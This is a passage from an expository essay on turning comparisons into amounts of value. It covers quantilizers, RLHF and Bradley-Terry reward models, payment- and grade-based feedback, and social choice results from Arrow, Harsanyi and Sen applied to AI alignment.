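Comparisons prevented the failures in the second and third rows, but caused a complete failure in the last. GRPO has the same strengths and weaknesses here because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no result can then score below about −2.6, however terrible. So agents can miss how bad a disaster is even when their designers give them amounts.

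The problem can be less serious when the judge compares whole attempts instead of single actions. In Yu's counterexample, the risky action wins 90 per cent of single comparisons. But suppose one agent takes the risky action 50 times in each attempt and another never does. The first agent comes out ahead only if it has at most two disasters, which happens about 11 per cent of the time. A judge who compares whole attempts will therefore usually prefer the cautious agent. Comparing whole attempts helps with losses that are common enough to show up in most attempts. If a disaster happens in one attempt in a million, the risk-taking agent will still win nearly every comparison.

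A low quantile has a similar limit. If the agent maximises its 5 per cent quantile, it will avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, because that quantile is −20 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, but it will ignore a 1 per cent chance of the same loss. Engineers can lower the quantile further, but they need many more trials to estimate it. Yu warns that comparisons alone give too little weight to rare, large losses. Where such losses matter, an engineer should set a separate limit on the chance of disaster or give the agent some measure of how bad a disaster would be.

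### Sampling from the top of a ranking

Ranks can also limit how hard an agent pursues a goal that its designers may have described badly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The agent starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and the likelihood of each. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10 per cent instead of taking the best one.

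A quantilizer limits the expected harm, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose a person would take a harmful action once in 1,000 times, and the quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent. In the worst case, every harmful action ranks in that top 10 per cent, where they make up one choice in 100, so the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as the person to cause harm. If it picks from the top 1 per cent, it is at most 100 times as likely. An agent that always takes the best-ranked action has no such limit, since a harmful action may rank first because the designers' utility function left out the harm.

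Once the agent has ranked the actions, only their order affects its choice, so exaggerating the utility of the top action doesn't make the agent more likely to choose it. But the agent still needs cardinal utility to rank actions with uncertain results by expected utility.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent makes many choices. If a harmful plan takes three steps and the agent picks from the top 10 per cent at each step, it may be 1,000 times as likely as the person to carry it out. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that much depends on the choice of base distribution.

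The cross-entropy method, an older search method, repeatedly samples solutions, keeps the best-scoring share and samples new solutions similar to those. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, proved that when scores are noisy, this optimises a quantile of each solution's results instead of the average. For example, suppose half the solutions always score 5, while the others score 10 on 30 per cent of trials and −100 on the rest. The top 10 per cent will consist entirely of risky solutions that happened to score 10, so the next sample will contain more risky solutions. A quantilizer that ranks actions by expected utility avoids this mistake if its estimates include the losses.

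*Embedded Agency (2019)* raises further problems with quantilizers. It is unclear where a trustworthy base distribution would come from, or how designers should decide how much risk to accept. Narrowing the range from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent will seem to improve performance, and may keep doing so until the agent suddenly fails. A quantilizer that builds new agents or modifies itself also has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

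## Recovering amounts of value from people's comparisons

Companies that make language models also train them on comparisons, but they usually turn the comparisons into amounts first. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three stages:

1. People read a prompt and two responses to it, and say which response is better.
2. Engineers fit a reward model to these choices, so that it tends to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score.
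3. They train the language model's policy to write responses with a high average score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the last two stages. Engineers train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. A response's score is how far its probability has risen since the start of training, so DPO turns choices into amounts in the same way as a separate reward model.

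The amounts matter because training involves trade-offs. A policy that answers thousands of prompts can't improve on all of them equally, and maximising the average score means accepting a loss of 1 on one prompt for a gain of 2 on another. But the policy doesn't choose which prompts it receives, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt wouldn't change which policy has the highest average. The scores therefore need a common unit across prompts, but not a common zero.

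### From win rates to differences in value

The usual source of that unit is the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

which rearranges to a − b = ln(P / (1 − P)). If people prefer A 73 per cent of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.

| Share of choices won by A | Difference in score |
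|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |

The differences add up, so we can test the model. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, then A is 2 points above C and should beat it 88 per cent of the time.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes training a reward model as logistic regression on differences in reward. It warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. A response with a score of 3 may be excellent or terrible, because only the difference between its score and the scores of other responses to the same prompt affects the predicted choices.

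The method works only if people are inconsistent. If everyone always preferred A to B, the formula would make the gap between them infinite, and perfectly consistent answers would reveal only the order of the options. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons contain more information about rewards than noiseless ones, because the error rate depends on the size of the gap. They stress that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

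Most real datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, so a reward model has to pool similar cases. For example, it might learn that responses that answer the question beat evasive ones 88 per cent of the time, and score them about 2 points apart. Large gaps are especially hard to measure. A response that wins 99 per cent of the time and one that wins 99.9 per cent differ by 2.3 points, but in 100 comparisons the first would lose about once and the second probably not at all.

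Finding a good response to a single prompt is easier than measuring the differences in value between responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) considers a set of responses in which people compare every pair once, with Bradley-Terry noise. As the set grows, the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons gets closer in value to the best one in the set.

### A typo and a dangerous error

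Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that win rates can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters. Suppose the better response in one pair only fixes an obvious spelling mistake, while the better response in another pair fixes dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone will prefer the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements the same size.

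I find this objection convincing. The unit of the Bradley-Terry scale is the gap that produces a 73 per cent win rate, so the scale measures how reliably people pick the better response. That reliability matches how much they care only if people make mistakes at the same rate whenever the same amount is at stake, and we have no reason to expect this for spelling and medicine. Ellsberg's warning about gambles applies here too, since the numbers depend on the operation we use to get them.

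The opposite mistake occurs when people overlook something important. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, supposes that the log odds of people choosing one response over another equal the true gap multiplied by an attention factor, plus any bias towards one response. If a subtle falsehood makes a response 4 points worse but readers' attention factor is only 0.1, then with no bias the better response wins 60 per cent of the time. It would win just as often if the true gap were 0.4 and readers noticed everything. Collecting more choices gives a better estimate of the 60 per cent but can't show which explanation is right.

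Uneven attention can even put the scores in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, the true order from best to worst is A, B, C. With moderate noise, A beats B 60 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C 88 per cent of the time because the difference between them is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley-Terry model puts B first. When people compare all pairs equally often, the model ranks options by their average win rate, or Borda score, which is 64 per cent for B and 60 per cent for A.

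Bradley-Terry scores therefore share the Borda score's weakness when results vary. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies by performance, gives an example in which one policy scores 1 on 70 per cent of trials and 0 on the rest, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The first policy wins 70 per cent of comparisons and so gets the higher Bradley-Terry score, even though it averages 0.7 and the second averages 0.85. Collecting more data does not correct this order and makes it look more certain.

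Xing also tested whether any set of scores could explain people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models. The analysis covered 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Circular patterns, which no scores can reproduce, made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from chance. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, though the result was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes also came from many people asking about different things, which could produce cycles even if everyone paid attention. The best scores still predicted the votes almost as well as possible, losing only 0.0034 bits per comparison, so the Bradley-Terry model is a good approximation for ranking whole chatbots. We can't tell from the votes whether the gaps between its scores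 measure importance.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum go beyond the Bradley-Terry model. They consider algorithms that choose a language model from those that training could produce, using only binary comparisons of responses to the same prompt. They prove that no such algorithm can find the model the developer most prefers for every possible preference and every possible set of models, however many comparisons it receives.

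The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the right dose of a medicine but leaves a typo in a letter, while model 2 corrects the typo but gets the dose wrong. A hospital and a publisher both prefer the right dose and the corrected letter. But the hospital prefers model 1 because it cares far more about the dose, and the publisher prefers model 2 because it would use a model almost entirely for letters. When they compare responses one prompt at a time, they give identical answers, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

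Trade-offs like this arise in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a run of DPO. The average loss, which measures how badly the model fits people's choices, fell, but the loss on 27 per cent of the prompts was higher than at the start. If one of the available models were best on every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it, and the weights would not matter.

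The theorem also treats each answer as a plain report of which response is better. A defender of the Bradley-Terry model can reply that the hospital would make fewer mistakes about doses than the publisher, so their win rates would differ. The theorem would then not apply, but this reply brings back the doubtful assumption that people's mistakes reveal what matters to them.

A better solution is to allow comparisons across prompts. We could ask the hospital whether it would rather have the right dose or the corrected letter. Its answer is still only a binary preference, but it is enough to choose between the two models. The question about the housewife's toaster and floor waxer is of the same kind.

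We can recover amounts by having people compare gambles. Suppose the hospital is indifferent between a model that is certain to correct the letter and one that has a 1 per cent chance of correcting the dose. Correcting the dose is then worth 100 times as much as correcting the letter. Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced this method, and Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for learning agents, that preferences between lotteries over whole courses of behaviour determine the total reward of each course, except for the choice of zero and unit. The lotteries must cover responses to different prompts, because the hospital and the publisher could agree about every gamble between responses to a single prompt too.

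Someone therefore has to compare improvements on different prompts, but can do so by ranking them. The theorem doesn't show that people have to supply numbers, although Whitfill and Slocum's subtitle says that alignment "needs cardinal human feedback". The difficulty is in making the comparisons in practice. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a person might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots she prefers overall, and they leave questions about lotteries to future work.

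### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their own remedy is to ask people the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If a labeller would pay $5 for the right dose and 50 cents for the corrected letter, the reward model learns gaps of 5 and 0.5. In training, it minimises the squared difference between its own gap and the payment:

(score of the better response − score of the worse one − payment)²

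Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, who gave more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. The labellers said that naming a payment made each judgement take only 6 to 10 per cent longer.

One experiment checked the results against people's overall preferences by using two models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers compared the responses on each prompt, named their payments, and then said which model they preferred as a whole. A version of DPO trained on the payments chose a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for ordinary DPO.

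The whole improvement comes from 48 cases in which the methods disagreed. The payment method was right in 44 of these and ordinary DPO in 16, with both counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. This is good evidence that the payments contained information about importance that the binary choices left out. But the same people supplied the payments and the overall preferences, so they may have formed their overall preferences by adding up their own payments. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may make the gain look larger than it is.

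They then used the payments to train a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | DPO with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the labeller's choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Picks the better response when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Picks the better response when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
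| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payments hardly changed how often the model agreed with the labellers, but they shifted that agreement towards the cases the labellers cared about more. The model lost a good deal of accuracy on style and gained a little on substance, which is the kind of trade the method is meant to make. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate was 2.1 percentage points higher with the payments. That is a relative increase of more than half, but both models lost nearly every time. Whitfill and Slocum did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. Scores on tests of knowledge and truthfulness barely differed.

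The gain was much larger in a simulation that took its preferences from an existing reward model. Training on exact gaps gave an average reward 50 per cent higher than training on binary choices, and it did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. The result shows how useful amounts would be if people could report them perfectly.

### Can we trust the payments?

No money changed hands, so the labellers could name any sum. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of experiments which found that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ greatly. Exaggerating every payment by the same factor, even a large one, would do no harm because it would change only the unit. Uneven exaggeration would matter, for example if people named large sums for safety because that seems the responsible answer.

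Five labellers are also very few, and each training example came from only one of them. On a small set that several people labelled, they agreed about 67 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen between two responses at random. The labellers were students and freelancers, and someone who doesn't need the medicine may have little idea what the right dose is worth to a patient.

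The method also requires the value of money to be proportional to its amount, so that $5 is worth exactly ten times as much as 50 cents. This is reasonable for small sums but not for large ones. Suppose a labeller has a budget of $100 and values the money she has left at its natural logarithm. She would pay about $9.50 for an improvement worth 0.1 on this scale, and about $63 for one worth 1. The second improvement is worth ten times as much to her, but she would pay less than seven times as much for it. The payments therefore understate the value of the most important improvements, which the method is supposed to bring out.

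Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation so that people who name large sums don't dominate. They justify this on the grounds that multiplying all the rewards by a constant leaves the preferences unchanged, but they use a different constant for each labeller. If one labeller judged mostly medical answers and another mostly small talk, dividing would make a typical medical correction count as much as a typical improvement in small talk, and the original problem would return. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would largely prevent this. Whitfill and Slocum also treat all the answers as evidence about one developer's preferences, so they set aside disagreement between users.

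### Speed as a sign of strength

Response times are easier to collect than payments, and people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference between them was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is still little but 350 times as much as the choice carried.

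*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times without assuming a formula that links them to strength of preference. The method sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest within a group, such as one person's answers, because some people are slower than others. It then trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps in value. If a person took 1.2 seconds to choose apples over oranges and 2.3 seconds to choose bananas over grapes, the model learns that the first gap is probably larger, but not by how much. A rich enough ranking of gaps determines a cardinal scale under suitable conditions, as Alt showed for Pareto's comparisons of changes.

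In tests with simulated people, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. However, response times would not solve the problem of the typo and the medicine, because a reader can spot a typo in a second but may need a minute to check a dose. The preference about the typo would therefore look stronger. Speed shows how easy a choice was, so it is a good guide to the strength of a preference only among choices that take similar effort to understand.

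### Graded comparisons

Many companies now ask people to say whether one response is slightly better, better or significantly better than the other. This gives some information about importance without requiring people to state an amount. If labellers call a corrected typo "slightly better" and a corrected dose "significantly better", the reward model can learn that the dose matters more. But if one corrected dose would have made the patient ill, another would have killed her, and both corrections get the top grade, the model can't learn the difference in importance from those grades.

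Engineers first used these grades by choosing numbers for them. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three such methods.

| Grade | Gap required by the margin method | Weight in training | Target win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 85% |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Negligibly better | 0 | not used | 65% |

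Meta tried the margins in the second column for its Llama 2 models. All three methods depend on invented amounts. The target win rates, for example, correspond to Bradley-Terry gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data, using ordered thresholds like the ones statisticians fit to survey answers. The thresholds divide the gap between two responses' scores into seven grades, from "significantly worse" through "about the same" to "significantly better". The version that worked best makes the thresholds symmetrical, so that "better" and "worse" are equally far from zero.

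They trained three language models on each of two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. The symmetrical method had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations. Its best result was 84.3 per cent, against 80.2 for the best older method, but in another case it scored 76.8 per cent against 80.7. The method is a useful improvement on average, but engineers can't count on it for a particular model.

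The method was better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 new comparisons, it gave the exact grade 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one grade 72.5 per cent of the time. Reward models trained by the older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached 16.1 and 48.7 per cent at best.

The new method also made 35 per cent fewer errors than a plain Bradley-Terry model on one benchmark, and when it scored the wrong response higher, the average margin was 0.50 rather than 3.83. The smaller margin may partly reflect a change of scale, because training penalises large thresholds, which can shrink all the scores. Dividing these margins by each model's typical score gap would give a fairer comparison.

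The grades help with the hospital's problem only if labellers use them the same way for every prompt. A labeller who reads "significantly better" as "much better, for a spelling correction" would give the typo and the dose the same grade, and learning the thresholds more carefully could not separate them.

### Grading one result at a time

A comparison also can't show that both options are bad. Raters can report this if they grade each result separately as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains a reward model on such grades without deciding how far apart the grades are. The method takes one robot attempt from each grade, adds up the rewards the model predicts for each attempt, and ranks the totals. If the attempts' grades are 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1² + 0² +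 1²)/3, or about 0.67. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to reduce this error.

They prove that, if the grades contain no mistakes, the method accepts every reward function that puts the grades in the right order and rejects all others. This guarantee concerns order, so many sets of amounts may satisfy it. But ranking whole attempts can still limit the amounts for single steps. If two fair steps rank above one good step and one worthless step, then a fair step must be worth more than the average of a good step and a worthless one. Skalse and colleagues show that such noiseless rankings determine everything about the rewards except their unit in some tasks, but leave much more undetermined in others.

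Kharyal and colleagues' method reached higher final scores than an earlier rating method and three comparison methods in four of six simulated robot tasks. The comparison methods learned from as many judgements, but each one required looking at two attempts. Eight people also graded attempts using as many grades as they liked, which ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different grades to attempts with similar true scores, but the new method still learned faster from their grades than the earlier rating method did. Most of the evidence comes from simulated raters, which apply the grades perfectly.

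*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines grades with comparisons to train a reward model for language models. The reward model assigns each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9, and training raises the chance that a score drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other. Where people or AI systems have also labelled a response bad, normal or good, training shifts its probability towards scores of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9 respectively.

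On the same language model, this method was 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the Bradley-Terry method. For a 32-billion-parameter model, adding the quality labels raised accuracy on two benchmarks and lowered it on two others, but it cut the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 per cent. The method compares responses by averaging the scores from 1 to 9, which treats the steps between them as equal. Taking the most probable score instead avoided this assumption but produced so many ties that accuracy fell by at least 8.7 points.

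### How many answers a ranking needs

Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, study how many answers it takes to find an order when engineers need only that. In their model, a person sees the same set of items many times. Each time, random noise shifts the value of every item, and she reports the resulting order. They count a ranking as accurate if it reverses only pairs whose true values differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε.

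Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of full rankings needed in the worst case is proportional to V/ε², where V is the variance of the noise and ε is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance therefore requires four times as many rankings. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. Their method achieves this rate even when the exact shape of the noise distribution is unknown, as long as the distribution belongs to a family that includes the normal and logistic distributions and its variance is below a known limit.

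Naming only the best item each time gives much less information than ranking them all. The number of answers grows as V/(pε²), where p is the chance that the least successful item comes first. An item that hardly ever wins gives the learner almost no evidence about whether it belongs last or second to last. With 20 items, p can't exceed 5 per cent, so the formula is at least 20 times as large as the one for full rankings. If the weakest item wins once in 1,000 times, it is 1,000 times as large. Ranking 20 responses takes a person far longer than picking the best one, so full rankings reduce the time needed by less than they reduce the number of answers. An engineer who wants only the best response can also ignore the order at the bottom.

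Inattention further increases the number of choices needed to tell which of two responses is better. Xing proves that this number grows with the inverse square of the attention factor, so people who notice half as much must answer about four times as many questions. If the better response wins only 52.5 per cent of the time, even the best method needs at least 324 choices to get the order right with 95 per cent reliability. Less noise always makes the order easier to find, but removing all of it would leave an engineer who wants amounts from the Bradley-Terry model with no evidence about the size of the gaps.

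## Adding up preferences across people

Suppose 100 people must choose together between options A and B. A is better for 51 of them, by 0.01 units of utility each, and B is better for the other 49, by 1 unit each. A majority votes for A, but the total gain from B is 49 units and the total gain from A is 0.51.

These totals can be compared only if a unit of utility is the same amount for everyone. On a cardinal scale the unit is arbitrary, so we can multiply the utilities of the 51 people by 100 without changing how any of them ranks lotteries. The total gain from A is then 51 units, more than the total from B. Anyone who thinks the group should choose B needs a reason to prefer the original units.

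### Arrow's theorem and the missing information

Kenneth Arrow, like Robbins, thought that comparing one person's utility with another's had no meaning, so he asked whether groups could manage with rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he wanted a method of combining preference orders to meet:

- It works whatever preference orders people have.
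- It always produces a preference order for the group, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- There is nobody whose strict preferences the group always adopts.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda score avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place down to one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 to 9, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order.

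Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that rankings contain too little information for judging a group's welfare. In 1970 he extended Arrow's framework to methods that use everyone's utilities, and proved that cardinal utilities alone don't help. Arrow's last condition allows a method to consider only two options at a time. Each person then has one gap in utility, and changing the unit can make that gap any size, so only its direction carries information. A third option could show whether the gap is large by that person's standards, but the condition forbids using it.

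Comparing utilities between people makes it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Suppose policy X gives Ann a utility of 9 and Bob 2, while policy Y gives Ann 5 and Bob 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes three rules that meet Arrow's conditions, each requiring a different kind of comparison.

| What we can compare between people | Rule | Choice |
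|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | Highest total | X, by 11 to 9 |
| Levels of welfare | Best result for the worst-off person (maximin) | Y, by 4 to 2 |
| Who is below a fixed line, here 3 | Fewest people below the line, with one person's preferences breaking ties | Y, by 0 to 1 |

If we add 100 to both of Bob's utilities, X still has the higher total, but Ann is now the worst off, so maximin switches from Y to X. If we instead replace all four utilities with their logarithms, maximin still selects Y, but Y now has the higher total.

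A compromise between the two rules needs even more information. We could add the square roots of people's utilities, so that gains to the worse off count for more. This rule favours X, but it would favour Y if we lowered all four numbers by 2, so it requires a meaningful zero. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even when we can compare levels and differences, the possible rules must ignore a range of facts about how welfare is distributed.

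Groups can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using ordered categories. If an odd number of people grade the options in words and the group ranks the options by median grade, the method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had not covered this possibility. But if the graders' standards can differ widely, a closely related impossibility theorem applies. A shared grade is therefore a coarse comparison of levels between people.

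### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Harsanyi argued that a group should use a sum, and he derived it from choices under risk. Mongin (1994) gives a compact statement of his 1955 aggregation theorem. Suppose that each person's preferences and the group's preferences all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. Then

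group's utility = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n people and a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights.

A small example shows where the sum comes from. Suppose Ann and Bob each get a utility of 1 from having a prize, 0.5 from sharing it and 0 from going without. Tossing a coin for the prize also gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between sharing and tossing. Under the condition, the group must be indifferent too, so its utility from sharing must be exactly halfway between its utilities from the two unequal outcomes, with no bonus for equality. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake will reject the condition, because the coin toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

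The theorem also does not determine the weights. In the opening example, a weight of 100 for each of the 51 people would make A the better choice. Harsanyi therefore gave a reason for adding utilities, but comparing them between people requires a separate basis.

Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up the wrong thing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers describe choices between gambles, so they reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as how well their lives go. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote Sen's complaint that the theorem has "no independent concept of individual utilities". Suppose Ann and Bob are cautious, and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives them well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first gives more total well-being, 100 against 72. But the utilities are 10 and 0 under the first policy and 6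 each under the second, so Harsanyi's sum favours the second by 12 to 10.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that this dispute is about words. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" did not refer to one definite scale, because nobody had settled how to measure the gaps between better and worse lives. Harsanyi was therefore free to propose a scale and work out its consequences. She accepts the separate objection about weights.

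Fleurbaey and Mongin instead imagine an observer who already ranks risk-free outcomes by adding up well-being, as Bentham did, and must then rank lotteries. If the outcomes are varied enough, Harsanyi's sum can match the observer's ranking only if each person's utility rises in a straight line with their well-being. This result ties utility to well-being only for someone who already accepts adding up well-being.

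The choice of scale can change who gets help. The woman who values every pound up to £100 equally is indifferent between £40 and a coin toss for £100 or nothing. Her neighbour values money in the same way but doesn't mind risk. If £0 scores 0 and £100 scores 1 for both, their choices between gambles put £40 at 0.5 for her and 0.4 for him, so maximising Harsanyi's sum would mean giving her the £40. Her dislike of gambling seems a poor reason to favour her. Even if Greaves is right about the word "well-being", a group still has to decide whether caution should affect who gets the money.

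### The case against comparing people

Robbins objected that no test could show that one person gains more than another. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* supports the narrower claim that people's choices alone don't determine how their strengths of preference compare. The example of Alice and Bob at the start illustrated this, since they could give identical answers about lotteries and still have very different lives.

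In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that one way of comparing well-being across people is possible but undesirable. Suppose well-being consists only in the satisfaction of preferences. Two people who each have what they most prefer must then be equally well off, because their preferences are fully satisfied. Two people at the bottom of their rankings must likewise be equally badly off. If their cardinal scales have a top and a bottom, the only correct comparison is then the zero-one rule, which scores everyone's best option 1 and worst option 0.

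This rule could justify the totals in the opening example. Under it, 49 people would face a choice between the best and worst things they can conceive of, while for the other 51 the two options would differ by a hundredth of that range.

But the rule has unattractive results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a person who is happy with cheap food with one who is satisfied only by caviar. Treating them as equally well off when each gets their favourite diet could commit society to spending far more on the second. The rule also breaks Arrow's last condition, because when a person comes to imagine a worse fate, his range widens and all his other preferences count for less. Hausman concluded that well-being can't be the satisfaction of preferences.

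In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub replies that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only possible way to make such comparisons. She also rejects his demand that an account of well-being allow ethically acceptable comparisons, because that demand would count against other plausible accounts of the good.

Hausman's argument supports Robbins less than it may seem to, because it rejects only one account of well-being. An account based on health, resources or what people are able to do still allows comparisons, although its defenders must say which goods matter and how much. Refusing to compare people's well-being doesn't avoid the problem. In the opening example, a group that refuses and votes instead will choose A, even if A is a trivial convenience for 51 people and a disaster for 49.

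### How much a ranking can cost

If we accept a common scale, we can ask how much a group loses by collecting only rankings. Computer scientists measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 10 means that it may achieve only a tenth of it.

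Distortion can be very large. Suppose diners fall into ten equal groups, each group ranks a different restaurant first, and everyone ranks an eleventh restaurant second. To put the diners on a common scale, assume that each diner's utilities for the eleven restaurants add up to 1.

If the method picks the eleventh restaurant, every diner may value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. The choice then has zero utility, so the distortion is infinite. If the method picks one group's favourite, that group may be almost indifferent, valuing every restaurant at about 1/11, while the other diners value their own favourite and the eleventh restaurant at ½ each. The chosen restaurant then has an average utility of about 0.009 and the eleventh about 0.459, a ratio of 50.5. With 100 groups and 101 restaurants, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 5,000.

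Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) report in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that any rule that always picks the same winner from the same rankings has a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options. Ten times as many options therefore make the distortion at least about a hundred times as large. Choosing the option with the most first places achieves this rate. The Borda score has infinite distortion, because it can pick an option that nobody ranks first and that has no value to anyone. Choosing by lottery can reduce the growth to about the square root of the number of options, since it gives each possible best option some chance.

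### When users disagree

Rankings cause such large losses because they record a slight preference in the same way as a strong one. Real choices are less consistent, and Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this inconsistency helps when AI companies collect comparisons from many users. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and each user's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model. The log odds of choosing one response over another are β times the gap in utility, so β measures how sharply choices respond to that gap. When β is 5, users choose the better response 99.3 per cent of the time if the gap is 1, but only 51.2 per cent of the time if it is 0.01. In the opening example, the 51 people who slightly prefer A would choose almost at random, and B would win about 74 per cent of comparisons.

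This correction is incomplete because the logistic curve that turns utility gaps into win rates flattens as the gaps grow. At a β of 5, a tiny gap raises the win rate above one half by 1.25 times the size of the gap, but a gap of 1 raises it by only 0.493. Per unit of utility, weak preferences therefore count for about 2.5 times as much as strong ones.

Gölz and colleagues show that this limits every method. Suppose about 2.5 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and the other responses at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. If the two groups are in exactly the right proportion, every response beats every other half the time. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.01, but if each user makes only one comparison, the data don't show which response is special. When there are many responses,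 no method can do better than guessing, however many users take part.

The smallest distortion that any method can guarantee is therefore

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

| β | Chance of choosing the better response when the gap is 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

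With noisy choices, the limit no longer depends on the number of options, which is a great improvement on firm rankings. If each user makes several comparisons, an elaborate method might do better by using patterns in their answers. The limit still holds for methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other response head to head, and most of the rules in use meet this condition.

### Nash learning and standard preference tuning

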